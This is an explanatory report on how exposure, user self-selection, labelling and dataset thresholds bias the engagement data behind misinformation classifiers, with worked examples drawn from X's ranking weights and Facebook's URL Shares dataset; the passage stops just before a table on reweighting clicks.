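# Selection bias in the user engagement data that trains misinformation classifiers: how it arises, how it is measured and what it does

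## How user engagement becomes training data for misinformation classifiers

A misinformation classifier estimates how likely it is that a post or news article is false. Its developers train it on examples already labeled true or false, and it learns whatever patterns distinguish the two. Some classifiers use only the text. Many also use engagement, meaning users' recorded reactions to a post (shares, likes, replies, clicks and reports). Platforms collect these reactions in huge numbers at little cost, and they provide information that the text lacks, such as whether the accounts spreading a story have spread hoaxes before.

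People can react only to what a platform shows them. A post that few people see produces little engagement data, a user who reads a story without reacting often leaves no record, and a post that nobody fact-checks has no label to train on. These gaps cause selection bias, which means the cases in the data differ systematically from the population the model is meant for because of how they entered the data.

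### Engagement as evidence about a post

Social-context classifiers use data on who engaged with a post and how it spread, either alone or together with the post's text. Some use a single post's propagation tree, in which the post is the root and each reply or repost is attached to the item it responds to or shares. Others add data on what each user did elsewhere on the platform. Another design links articles that share readers, without using the shape of the spread.

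*Revisiting Fake News Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this last design. It starts with a matrix E that has one row per user and one column per article, where each entry counts how often that user reposted that article. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose, A = EᵀE, gives a weight for the link between each pair of articles. The weight is 3 if three users each reposted both articles once, and 0 if no user reposted both.

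Such links help because users are consistent in what they repost. Kim and colleagues found that most users with at least three reposts had reposted almost only fake news or almost only real news, so an unchecked article reposted by the same users as known hoaxes is suspect. On celebrity news, a text-only model (BERT) classified 76.4% of articles correctly, and a standard graph model that also used social links (GraphSAGE) classified 87.5% correctly. On political news the gap was much smaller, with 84.2% for BERT and 85.4% for GraphSAGE.

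### One classifier from input to output

Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines text, reply trees and user histories from Reddit and Twitter, which they present in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*. Its input is a post, the comments under it, the reply links between them, and the identity of every author.

The system first builds a graph of all users in the training data, connecting two of them if one commented on the other's post or replied to the other's comment. An algorithm called node2vec then samples paths through this graph and gives each user a list of 128 numbers, so that users with similar neighbourhoods get similar lists. A language model separately turns the text of each post and comment into 256 numbers. Joining these to the author's 128 gives 384 numbers for every item in the tree, representing both its text and its author.

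A graph neural network then updates the numbers for each post and comment. In each of its three layers, it uses the numbers of the items directly connected to that post or comment, so information from a reply can reach the post. The system takes a weighted average of the post's final numbers and the mean of its comments' final numbers, and a last component uses the result to label the post fake or true. Adding the user information raised accuracy by 6 to 8% compared with using the post's text alone.

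The system's information about a user comes entirely from comments and posts. Someone who read a hundred hoaxes without replying to any has no links to them. A cold user, one who appears at test time with no history in the training data, has no list of numbers, so Karnam and colleagues had to approximate one from existing users. Cold users were 27% of those in their Reddit data.

### Engagement as a label

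User reactions can also supply the labels. The Chinese platform WeChat lets readers report a suspicious article and explain why. In *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict from the wording of these reports whether experts would call the article fake. They used it to label 22,981 reported articles that no expert had checked. These labels were error-prone, so a second model discarded those that did not improve accuracy, and a third learned from the rest to judge articles by their headlines. On later news, this third model reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the same kind of network trained only on expert labels.

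A report on its own is a poor label because most of the reported but unchecked articles were real news, according to Wang and colleagues. The experts received only reported articles, including those used for testing. The 82.4% therefore describes the detector's performance on reported articles, and its performance on unreported ones is unknown.

Crowd notes are a more careful source. In Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), volunteers attach corrections to posts, and a correction becomes public once raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) turned helpful notes from 2025 into 15,992 labelled claims. They kept one note per post, dropped notes about images and video, and restricted the rest to five languages and to politics and finance. They also required that the original post still be retrievable and be in the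 same language as the note. A language model then extracted claims from the remaining 11,545 pairs of posts and notes. A claim is labelled false if the note refutes it and true if the note supports it.

In an audit, the labels matched independent judgements of the facts for 90.3% of examples. But even the 9,970 true claims come from material surrounding posts that somebody thought needed a note, so the data lacks ordinary true statements that attract no correction.

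### Engagement as a trigger for checking

The third use comes earlier, when a platform decides which posts a human should look at. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) describes a classifier that used user reports, comments expressing disbelief and the past record of the page sharing the post to predict the probability that an outside fact-checker would rate the post false. Facebook used that prediction to decide what to send to fact-checkers. A product manager said there are "no clean signals about false news", and reports alone did not start a check because people also report posts they merely dislike.

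Meta's *How fact-checking works*, a page updated in April 2025, describes much the same signals for countries outside the United States. Inside the United States, Meta was then replacing professional fact-checking with its own version of Community Notes. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there, as The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported. Meta's oversight board objected that the notes often rely on fact-checks. As notes replace fact-checks, more of the verdicts used to train classifiers will come from volunteers who choose what to annotate.

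Since June 2024, any X user can request a note on a post. If a recent post collects enough requests, both in number and relative to its views, X displays them to contributors with a good record of writing helpful notes. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, found that displaying requests led these contributors to write notes faster. Posts with requests averaged 4.8 million views, compared with 2.2 million for posts that received notes. *Request a Note*, an analysis of 98,685 requested posts, found that requests prompted top contributors to write notes on only 12% of them.

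### Four filters between a post and the training data

Take one user and one post on a platform. Their encounter can become a labelled record in the training data only if the platform shows the post to the user, the user reacts, a dataset captures the reaction, and somebody gives the post a verdict. The probability of all four is a product:

P(in the training data) = P(shown) × P(reaction | shown) × P(recorded | shown, reaction) × P(labelled | shown, reaction, recorded)

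The vertical bar means "given that". The product is the record's inclusion probability, the chance that something on the platform ends up in the dataset. With invented but plausible values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.01, it is 0.00004, or one encounter in 25,000.

A low chance of getting through the filters into the dataset does little harm if it is the same for every post, because the developers only end up with less data. Bias arises when that chance varies with something that matters to the classifier. Suppose 1% of posts on a platform are false, and false posts get through the filters thirty times as often as true ones. Then about 23% of the posts in the dataset will be false.

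Small differences in exposure can also accumulate into large ones. Many datasets keep only posts with at least one reaction. If each viewer independently has a 1% chance of reacting, a post with 10 viewers has about a 10% chance of being kept, and a post with 500 viewers has about a 99% chance.

Some posts are also missing from the data because they can't be retrieved. When Pilarski and Pröllochs tried to retrieve the posts that 672,732 notes referred to, 17% of the attempts failed because the post was gone, the account was protected or X had suspended the account.

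The formula uses conditional probabilities because the filters influence one another. A user's report makes a check more likely, so reaction affects labelling. Meta may show a post lower in the feed once its software predicts misinformation, before any human has reviewed it, so a predicted label affects who sees the post. Researchers also don't always follow the order of the formula. Some start from a list of verdicts and then search for matching posts. The product rule still holds if each probability is conditional on the steps already taken.

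### Why a missing share is ambiguous

Exposure means that a platform showed a post to a user, whether or not the user reacted. An engagement log, the record of reactions, often lacks the exposures that led to none. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Understanding of Fake News Dissemination on Social Media*, expressed the consequence in a short equation for user u and story i:

Y_ui = O_ui × R_ui

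Y is 1 if the user shared the story, O is 1 if the user saw it, and R is 1 if the user is interested enough to share it on seeing it. Each is otherwise 0, so Y = O × R. The same idea appears in research on recommender systems. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) describes an earlier model in which the probability of a click is the probability of exposure times the item's relevance to the user.

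A recorded share (Y = 1) shows that the user saw the story (O = 1) and was willing to share it (R = 1). When no share is recorded, both O and R remain unknown. The user may have seen the story and chosen not to share it, may have missed a story they would have shared, or may have missed one they would not have shared anyway. Treating all three cases as lack of interest confuses the platform's choices about what to show with the user's choices about what to share.

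The probability P(Y = 1) is θ × γ, where θ is the exposure propensity, or the probability that the user saw the story, and γ is the probability that the user is interested in it. Multiplying the two assumes that exposure and interest are independent for a given user and story, which is a strong assumption for platforms that try to show people what they will react to.

Raw counts can be misleading, and the propensity corrects for this. For example, suppose a false story circulates in two groups of 1,000 users each.

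| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw the story | 800 | 100 |
| Users who shared it | 40 | 20 |
| Shares per user who saw it | 5% | 20% |
| Exposure propensity | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shares divided by propensity | 50 | 200 |

An engagement log without exposures contains only the shares in the second row, 40 and 20, so the first group looks twice as likely to share the story. Per exposure, the second group is four times as likely to share it. Dividing each group's shares by its propensity restores the right ratio: 40 / 0.8 = 50 and 20 / 0.1 = 200. These are the expected numbers of shares if the story had reached all 1,000 users in each group.

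Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed case 1/p times, where p, the propensity, is the probability of observing that case. A share in the first group (p = 0.8) counts 1.25 times and a share in the second (p = 0.1) counts 10 times, because each one also represents people who would have shared the story but never had the chance. Every propensity must be above zero, since weighting can't estimate what a group would have done if none of its members saw the story. Small propensities also make estimates unstable, because one more share in the second group would raise its weighted total by 10.

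In the same example, a model that codes every missing share as a "no" makes more errors about the second group. In the first group, 960 users did not share the story, and 10 of them would have done so had they seen it (5% of the 200 it never reached). In the second group, 980 did not share it, and 180 of them would have. The model is therefore wrong about 1% of the users who did not share in the first group and 18% in the second.

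### Three ways for data to be missing

The correction worked because of an unstated assumption that the users who saw the story were typical of their group. Statisticians distinguish three situations in which values are missing. In the example, the missing value is R, the interest of the users who never saw the story.

Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing. This would have been true if the platform had shown the story to a random tenth of its users. Both groups would then have had the same exposure, and comparing their raw counts would have been fair.

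Data are missing at random if the chance of being missing depends only on recorded information. The name is misleading, because that chance can vary greatly between groups, from 0.2 to 0.9 in the example. Weighting by group removes the bias in this case because group membership is known and exposure within each group is random.

Data are missing not at random if the chance of being missing depends on the unseen value, even after accounting for everything observed. Suppose the platform picked its 100 users in the second group by predicting who would share, and 20% of them did. Only 2% of the 900 it passed over would have shared, so the true total for the group is 20 + 18 = 38, but the weighted estimate is still 200. If the first group's 50 is correct, the second group is less prone to share than the first, and the weighted estimates rank them in the wrong order.

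The log shows 40 shares and 20 shares in both versions of the story, so an analyst cannot tell from it which version is true. Outside information can help. For example, if the platform had kept the scores it used to pick viewers, an analyst could work out a propensity for each user instead of each group, and the data might again be missing at random given those scores. Cheng and colleagues treat the sharing of fake news as missing not at random, but they use the term more loosely, for cases where the chance that data are missing varies for unknown reasons.

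### The datasets behind most experiments

Platforms rarely release logs that include exposures, so academic researchers rely on a few public datasets. One of these, *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018), has two parts. The PolitiFact part holds 432 fake and 624 real political articles, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The GossipCop part holds 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles about celebrities. For both parts, the researchers started with the articles and searched Twitter for their headlines, which yielded about 560,000 tweets for PolitiFact and 1.4 million for GossipCop.

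The fake and real articles in the GossipCop dataset come from different sources. The GossipCop website rated entertainment stories from 0 to 10, and because it set out to expose false ones, almost 90% of its stories scored below 5. Shu and colleagues used those as the fake articles. They took the real articles from a single outlet, E! Online, and counted everything it published as true.

In the GossipCop part, users who posted fake stories averaged about two tweets of them each, while users who posted real stories averaged about eleven. In the PolitiFact part, both figures are below two. A classifier that uses social context could therefore do well on GossipCop by recognising the accounts that habitually post E! Online links. This may explain some of the graph model's eleven-point lead over the text model on GossipCop.

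*r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019) presents a dataset of 1,063,106 submissions from 22 Reddit communities, dating from March 2008 to October 2019. The researchers gave each submission the label of its community instead of checking it individually, so everything from a satire forum counts as fake and everything from an ordinary news forum counts as true. They also dropped submissions whose score, which reflects users' votes for and against, was below 1, so engagement helped determine which submissions entered the dataset.

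Later experiments rarely use these collections whole, and the mix of fake and real changes with each round of filtering.

| Dataset | Version | Fake | Real | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Shu and colleagues | 432 | 624 | 41% |
| PolitiFact | Kim and colleagues | 315 | 282 | 53% |
| GossipCop | Shu and colleagues | 5,323 | 16,817 | 24% |
| GossipCop | Kim and colleagues | 1,999 | 6,764 | 23% |
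| GossipCop | Karnam and colleagues | 2,732 | 2,732 | 50% |
| Fakeddit, including 92,444 unreleased items | Nakamura and colleagues | 628,501 | 527,049 | 54% |
| Fakeddit | Karnam and colleagues | 179,961 | 402,753 | 31% |

The drop in the last two rows comes largely from requiring submissions to have text and at least one comment. Karnam and colleagues set these conditions because their classifier works on reply trees, and 40% of the submissions with text had no comment. Part of the explanation is probably that Fakeddit counts doctored pictures posted as replies in a photo-editing forum as separate fake submissions, and few people reply to a reply. Fake items fell from a majority of the data to less than a third.

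## How ranking systems and users' own choices decide who sees a post

Exposure is the first of the four filters between a post and the training data. Users influence what they see by following accounts, searching, and spending more or less time on the site. The platform chooses which posts go into each feed and in what order. X is the best-documented case because it has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You.

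### How X fills a feed

According to Twitter's March 2023 blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions each time a user opened For You. On average, half came from accounts the user followed. A model predicted how likely the user was to engage with each of those accounts, and the more likely the engagement, the more of that account's posts became candidates.

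The other half came from accounts the user didn't follow. Some of these posts had drawn engagement from people the user followed or from people with similar tastes. A larger share came from systems that matched posts to users' interests. One of these systems sorted users into about 145,000 communities and assigned each post to the communities whose members were liking it. A post with no likes yet had little chance of reaching strangers this way.

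Two models ranked the candidates. The simpler one, the light ranker, discarded the weakest. The heavy ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, estimated ten probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance that the user would like or reply to it. The software combined these into a score, sorted the posts, applied filters and mixed in advertisements. It did this about 5 billion times a day. Twitter served over 150 billion posts a day, so even if all of them came through For You, each run showed only about 30 posts on average, or 2% of its candidates.

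In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version of X's code. By then the system gathered about 1,700 candidate posts, and X's language model, Grok, helped to moderate, annotate and rank posts. They traced each decision in the finished feed back to the code behind it. At 13 points they reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, so an outsider can't calculate a post's exposure propensity from the code.

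### From predictions to a score

The score is a weighted sum of the predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react in a particular way, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. In 2023 the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

X released a new codebase on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A model built on Grok now made the predictions, but X said the final score was still a weighted combination of them. In August, X added the working weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The reply weight had fallen to 5.0. A list in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) shows that reposts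 and likes kept their old weights.

The table below scores two invented posts for the same user, with quotes and other reactions left out.

| | Post A | Post B | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a reply | 1% | 0.2% | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Predicted chance of a repost | 2% | 6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Predicted chance of a like | 10% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with 2023 weights | 0.205 | 0.212 | | |
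| Score with August 2026 weights | 0.120 | 0.195 | | |

Post A is five times as likely as post B to draw a reply, but post B ranks higher under both sets of weights because its likes and reposts outweigh post A's advantage in replies.

A post's ranking score does not directly give the probability that a user will see it. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of between two and four. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the reach. A higher score brings some extra viewers, whose reactions then bring more, so the final effect could be smaller or larger and varies from post to post.

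The weights also affect which users get the chance to report a post. Foreground Digital lists a weight of −234 for a predicted report, a size that partly reflects how rare reports are. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would therefore subtract 0.234, which is more than either post's total score under the August weights. Because X makes these predictions for each user separately, the people most likely to report a post are the least likely to see it. A classifier trained on user reports, like the one built for WeChat, would lack many of the reports it needs on any platform that ranks this way.

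### Exposure of low-credibility posts

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that the weighted sum itself helps misinformation. They treat likes and reposts, which take one click, as quick reactions, and replies and quotes, which take some reading and writing, as considered ones. In a sum, enough quick reactions can always make up for a lack of considered ones, as they did for post B. If misinformation draws mostly quick reactions, it will get more exposure than it would under a rule that required some considered reactions first.

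Their evidence comes from 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, collected by keyword between May and November of that year. They labelled a post low-credibility if its links matched only a list of unreliable sites called Iffy+, and high-credibility if its links matched only a list of mainstream outlets. Just 2.2% of the posts received either label. Because the labels depend on links, an accurate story from an unreliable site counts as low-credibility, and a false claim without a link has no label.

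Li and Gao then compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts that had the same total engagement. The low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while the high-credibility posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Both groups averaged about eight likes. Excluding likes, replies made up an average of 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46.4% with high-credibility posts.

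Li and Gao built a simulation to find out what a different scoring rule would do. They trained a small version of the heavy ranker to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes from 18 features of the post, its author and the time of day. The simulator gave each post exposure in proportion to its score, with about 101 exposures for a post with the median score and a ceiling of 50,000. It then drew engagement at random, using the exposure and the predicted probabilities. They ran the simulation with 2,500 posts of each kind, changing only the scoring rule.

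The most effective rule shrank a post's score when its predicted replies and quotes fell below a threshold. It reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure by up to about 8%, depending on the threshold. Changing the weights had a much smaller effect. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74.3% shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts, and X's August 2026 weights made no significant difference.

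The corpus also includes each post's impression count on X, so Li and Gao could check their simulated exposure against real counts for 18,884 labelled original posts.

| | Real impressions | Simulated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share going to low-credibility posts | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Average for a low-credibility post, as a fraction of the average for a high-credibility post | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Share going to the most-seen tenth of posts | 98.1% | 82.5% |

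On average, low-credibility posts were seen about a third as often as high-credibility ones. The paper's wording can obscure this, because it describes the gate as "narrowing" the gap between the two. Li and Gao calculate the gap as low minus high, which is already negative in the real data, and the gate pushes low-credibility posts further behind. They claim that these posts get more exposure than they would under a stricter rule, which can be true even if the posts get less exposure than mainstream news. The impression counts also don't show how much of the difference comes from the ranker, since accounts that link to mainstream outlets may have more followers.

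The concentration matters at least as much for training data. If a tenth of the posts receive 98.1% of the impressions, the average post in that tenth receives about 465 times as many as the average post in the rest. An engagement log from such a platform therefore consists almost entirely of reactions to a small minority of posts. The simulation spreads exposure more evenly than X did, so it understates this problem.

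The difference in reply shares also seems to depend on measuring credibility by source. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 of the labelled posts and found that the gate moved misleading posts down slightly less than the others. Similarly, 851 posts with Community Notes, nearly all marked misleading, relied less on quick reactions than comparable posts without notes. A classifier trained on source labels could therefore learn that a low share of replies indicates falsehood, when in this corpus it indicates a type of outlet.

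### What users choose for themselves

Self-selection is everything users do to choose which posts they see. Someone who follows a page that publishes hoaxes will see more of them, and is probably also more willing to share them. This breaks the assumption that exposure and interest are independent, even on a platform that shows every post from followed pages in chronological order.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate blames algorithms too much and neglects users' own demand for misinformation. Their review found that exposure was low overall and concentrated in small groups. Around the 2016 US election, for example, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. The average member of that 1% saw about 400 times as many of these links as the average member of the other 99%.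 Assigning every user the same probability of exposure would therefore give an estimate far too low for the 1% and too high for nearly everyone else.

Much of the evidence about user demand comes from YouTube. Viewers followed a link from outside YouTube in 41% of views of videos that researchers had classified as far-right, and came directly from another video on the site in 36%. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. In another study, bots that were given real people's viewing histories and then followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than those people had.

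These figures support a large role for users' choices, but they don't measure it exactly. The 0.4% is a share of recommendations, which are so numerous that even a small share can produce many views. An outside link may also have reached the viewer through another platform's ranking system. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that feedback between users and algorithms makes their effects hard to separate, and that nearly all the research comes from the United States and Western Europe.

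An experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched randomly chosen volunteers from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. On those platforms at that time, the ranked feed showed people more content from politically like-minded sources and less from untrustworthy ones than the chronological feed did.

Users' decisions about whether to react in public are another source of selection. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in the United States in which fake news sites received 2.5% of clicks in representative data, but 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times. A dataset built from widely shared links would make fake news sites' share of clicks look almost three times as large as it was.

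### What audits attribute to ranking

Audits of ranking systems usually measure amplification, which is how much more exposure a type of content gets than it would under a baseline such as a chronological feed of followed accounts. An amplified post can still reach fewer people than other posts, so amplification of low-credibility content wouldn't contradict Li and Gao's impression counts.

Twitter ran its own randomised test comparing its ranked feed with a chronological one. Huszár and colleagues (2022) found that the ranked feed amplified right-leaning political content, as Li and Gao note in their review of earlier research. Li and Gao also cite Milli and colleagues (2025), who found that the ranked feed amplified divisive content users said they did not want, and an observational study by Corsi (2024) that documented amplification of low-credibility content.

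A newer audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents in place of people. It ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the US election, 5 November 2024. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 fixed personas, built from census data and a survey of political types. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. The audit recorded over 200,000 exposures in X's For You feed and its chronological Following feed.

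The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the Following feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning personas. Changing an account's stated age, gender or location had little effect on average but changed what some personas saw. By using identical personas, Morosini and colleagues could separate the platform's response to a profile from differences in behaviour, which audits with human volunteers can't do. However, they report on politics and toxicity, so their results are not direct evidence about exposure to misinformation.

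In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added to its ranking of political content a prediction of whether users would call a post worth their time. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), this reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

The two bodies of evidence mostly address different questions. Budak and colleagues find that people who see a lot of false or extreme content do so largely because they look for it. The audits measure how ranking changes the mix of posts people would get from the accounts they follow, and they show clear shifts. For untrustworthy sources, the direction of the shift differs between the Facebook and Instagram experiment and Corsi's study of Twitter, so a developer can't apply a correction from one platform to another.

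### How exposure and engagement feed each other

X trains its ranking models on engagement, and the models' scores then determine which posts can get more of it. Twitter trained its 2023 heavy ranker continuously on users' interactions, so the posts users had already seen influenced its later predictions.

Ranking can turn a small chance difference in views into a large one. Suppose two posts are equally appealing, and 5% of viewers react to each. By chance, one starts with 600 viewers and the other with 400, so they collect 30 and 20 reactions. A crude ranker then divides the next 1,000 viewers in proportion to the square of the reaction counts, because the top positions get most of the attention. The first post's share of viewers rises from 60% to 69%. If the pattern repeats, its share reaches 84% and then 96%, even though viewers react to both posts at the same rate.

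A platform can avoid this particular mistake by dividing reactions by viewers, which gives 5% for both posts, but researchers who have only the engagement log can't do this.

X shows signs of such a loop. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recorded the For You and Following feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them about their values. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match those values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the ranker appeared to respond by showing them more such posts, as 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

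The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the extra exposure. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that angry replies had led people to see more such content. He said X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a much larger weight, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. His account also weakens the case for treating replies as considered reactions, since a gate that rewards replies could reward posts that provoke arguments. Li and Gao found that their gate still worked when they divided the reactions differently, but they kept the ranker fixed, so their simulation could not show how a retrained ranker would behave.

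### When a detector removes its successor's evidence

A misinformation detector affects later training data when a platform demotes the posts the detector flags, as Meta may do. Demoted posts get fewer of the shares, comments and reports that the next social-context classifier would learn from.

Suppose a false post would normally reach 1,000 people, and 2% of them, or 20 people, would react. If a detector flags the post and the platform cuts its reach by 80%, only 200 people see it and about four react. A dataset that requires at least five reactions would keep nearly all such posts at full reach but only about 37% of the demoted ones.

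Demotion mainly reduces engagement with the false posts that the old detector recognised. The false posts it missed and most true posts keep their full engagement. A new classifier trained on this data would have little engagement evidence about the kinds of hoaxes the old detector caught. It might also learn that flagged posts spread poorly, which is an effect of the demotion, and then fail on similar posts that no detector has yet demoted.

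Pagan (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, simulated a recommender whose recommendations change users' opinions, which in turn change what it recommends. In the simulation, penalising content that was very negative or novel, two traits common in false stories, cut the spread of misinformation by up to 76% while maintaining overall engagement. If a real platform achieved a similar reduction, it would also collect less data on how misinformation spreads. How much accuracy a detector trained on that data would lose depends on whether its developers know which posts the platform demoted.

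Human corrections can also affect later engagement. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares engagement before and after an account's first correction on X. Replies to the account's later posts fell, mostly in the first week, while its overall posting hardly changed. If a classifier uses recent replies to an account, its input would therefore reflect the earlier correction as well as the audience's reaction to the new post.

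A platform could reduce these problems by recording every demotion alongside the engagement. Its developers could then treat four reactions from 200 viewers differently from four reactions from 1,000. Outside researchers rarely have that information, although X began to release some of it in August 2026. According to a report relayed by Slashdot, users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has applied labels to their account or posts. Researchers could ask volunteers for these files, but the volunteers would also be self-selected.

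## How datasets leave out posts and users

Some reactions to posts never reach a dataset that researchers can use. The people who build datasets leave out many posts and users, usually for practical reasons such as privacy or cost. The effect is easiest to see in a dataset that Facebook released for research, because researchers could compare it with an independent record of what people clicked.

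### Facebook's URL Shares dataset

In February 2020, Facebook and Social Science One, a consortium that arranges academic access to company data, released the URL Shares dataset. They processed about a billion gigabytes of raw data to make it, according to the announcement quoted in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* (Price, 2020). The first release covered 38 million links that people shared on Facebook between January 2017 and July 2019.

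For each link, the dataset gives the number of users who viewed, clicked on, shared or otherwise reacted to it, by month, country, age and gender. For American users it also gives a political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages they followed. Some links also have verdicts from fact-checkers. The dataset avoids the main weakness of an ordinary engagement log because it counts views as well as reactions.

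To protect users' privacy, Facebook added random noise to the counts and included a link only if about 100 different users had shared it with the privacy setting "Public". The threshold was meant to keep out links to private material, such as family photo albums and personal payment pages, but it also kept out other links that people clicked on but rarely shared publicly.

### What the threshold did to the share of fake news

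Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, using a panel run by the research company Nielsen that recorded every web page a representative group of Americans visited on desktop computers. Facebook adds a tag to the address when someone clicks a link in its feed, so the researchers could pick out those clicks. They drew a random sample of 1,000 links from December 2018 and looked up each one in Facebook's dataset.

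They counted a link as fake news if it led to one of 624 sites that researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. For other news, they used links to a list of more than 9,000 sites.

| December 2018 | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks in the Nielsen panel | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
| Share of clicks in Facebook's dataset, as first released | 10% | 38% | 52% |
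| Panel links that were also in Facebook's dataset | 84% | 50% | 23% |
| Share of panel clicks after dropping links missing from Facebook's dataset | 7% | 39% | 55% |

Fake news made up four times as large a share of clicks in Facebook's dataset as in the panel. The match rates in the third row account for most of the gap. A fake-news link in the panel was almost four times as likely to be in the dataset as a link that wasn't news. When Allen and colleagues dropped the links missing from Facebook's dataset, fake news rose from 2.5% to 7% of the panel's clicks.

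The omitted links were mostly ones that people have little reason to share. In a separate comparison of the 2,000 most popular websites, shops received 7.7% of clicks in the panel and 1.0% in Facebook's dataset, while gaming sites received 2.9% and 0.1% respectively. Many of these clicks probably came from personalised advertisements, which can attract many clicks without any public shares.

Facebook then checked the threshold against its complete records. Of 16.2 billion links, 38.2 million (0.24%) passed it. Of the 37,860 links that fact-checkers had labelled false, 8,660 (23%) did. A link labelled false was therefore almost 100 times as likely to enter the dataset as the average link.

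The bias is much smaller when measured in shares. The threshold kept 48% of all public shares and 99% of the public shares of false links, so it only about doubled the false links' proportion of shares. This smaller bias would affect researchers who add up shares, while the larger one would affect a classifier that treats each link as one training example.

Part of the hundredfold difference comes from labelling. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) points out that Facebook's fact-checkers concentrated on viral posts. The links they labelled false were therefore more likely than other false links to have many shares. Even so, 29,200 of the labelled links fell below the threshold, with an average of about seven public shares each. A classifier trained on the dataset would have almost no examples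 of false stories that failed to spread.

This also explains why the dataset contained 84% of the fake-news links in the panel but only 23% of the links labelled false. The panel sample included only links that somebody had clicked, which favours popular ones, while Facebook's count weighted every labelled link equally. The two analyses also defined falsehood differently, one by website and the other by individual link.

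### The missing half of US users

On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced that it had mistakenly left out of the US data every user whose political leaning it could not estimate, roughly half of its US users. Allen and colleagues had published their results less than seven weeks before the announcement, and Bailey and colleagues had presented their study of misinformation two weeks before it. Bailey and colleagues added a note saying that their study described only users whose political leaning Facebook could estimate.

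*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) studied the missing users with later data that included them. They had three times as many views of popular news links as users whose leaning Facebook had estimated, but a similar total of likes, comments, shares and other active reactions. They seem to have been a large group who read or scrolled past news without doing much else. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that this low activity may partly explain why Facebook could not assign them a leaning.

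After Facebook corrected the data, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in an addendum to their paper. Fake news now made up 7% of clicks in the dataset instead of 10%, while other news made up 36% and everything else 57%. The dataset still overstated fake news, but by about three times instead of four.

The error had in effect limited the data to politically active users, which raised fake news from 7% to 10% of clicks. If the missing users made half of all clicks, only about 4% of theirs went to fake news. The correction also strengthened the evidence that the threshold biased the data. The corrected figures were close to the 7%, 39% and 55% that the panel gave for links in the dataset, which made other explanations, such as the panel's lack of mobile users, less likely.

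### Reweighting the clicks

The match rates estimate inclusion probabilities, so they can serve as p in inverse propensity weighting, which weights each click by 1/p. A click on fake news counts 1/0.84, or 1.2 times, a click on other news counts twice, and any other click counts 4.3 times. The table shows the corrected data with these weights applied.

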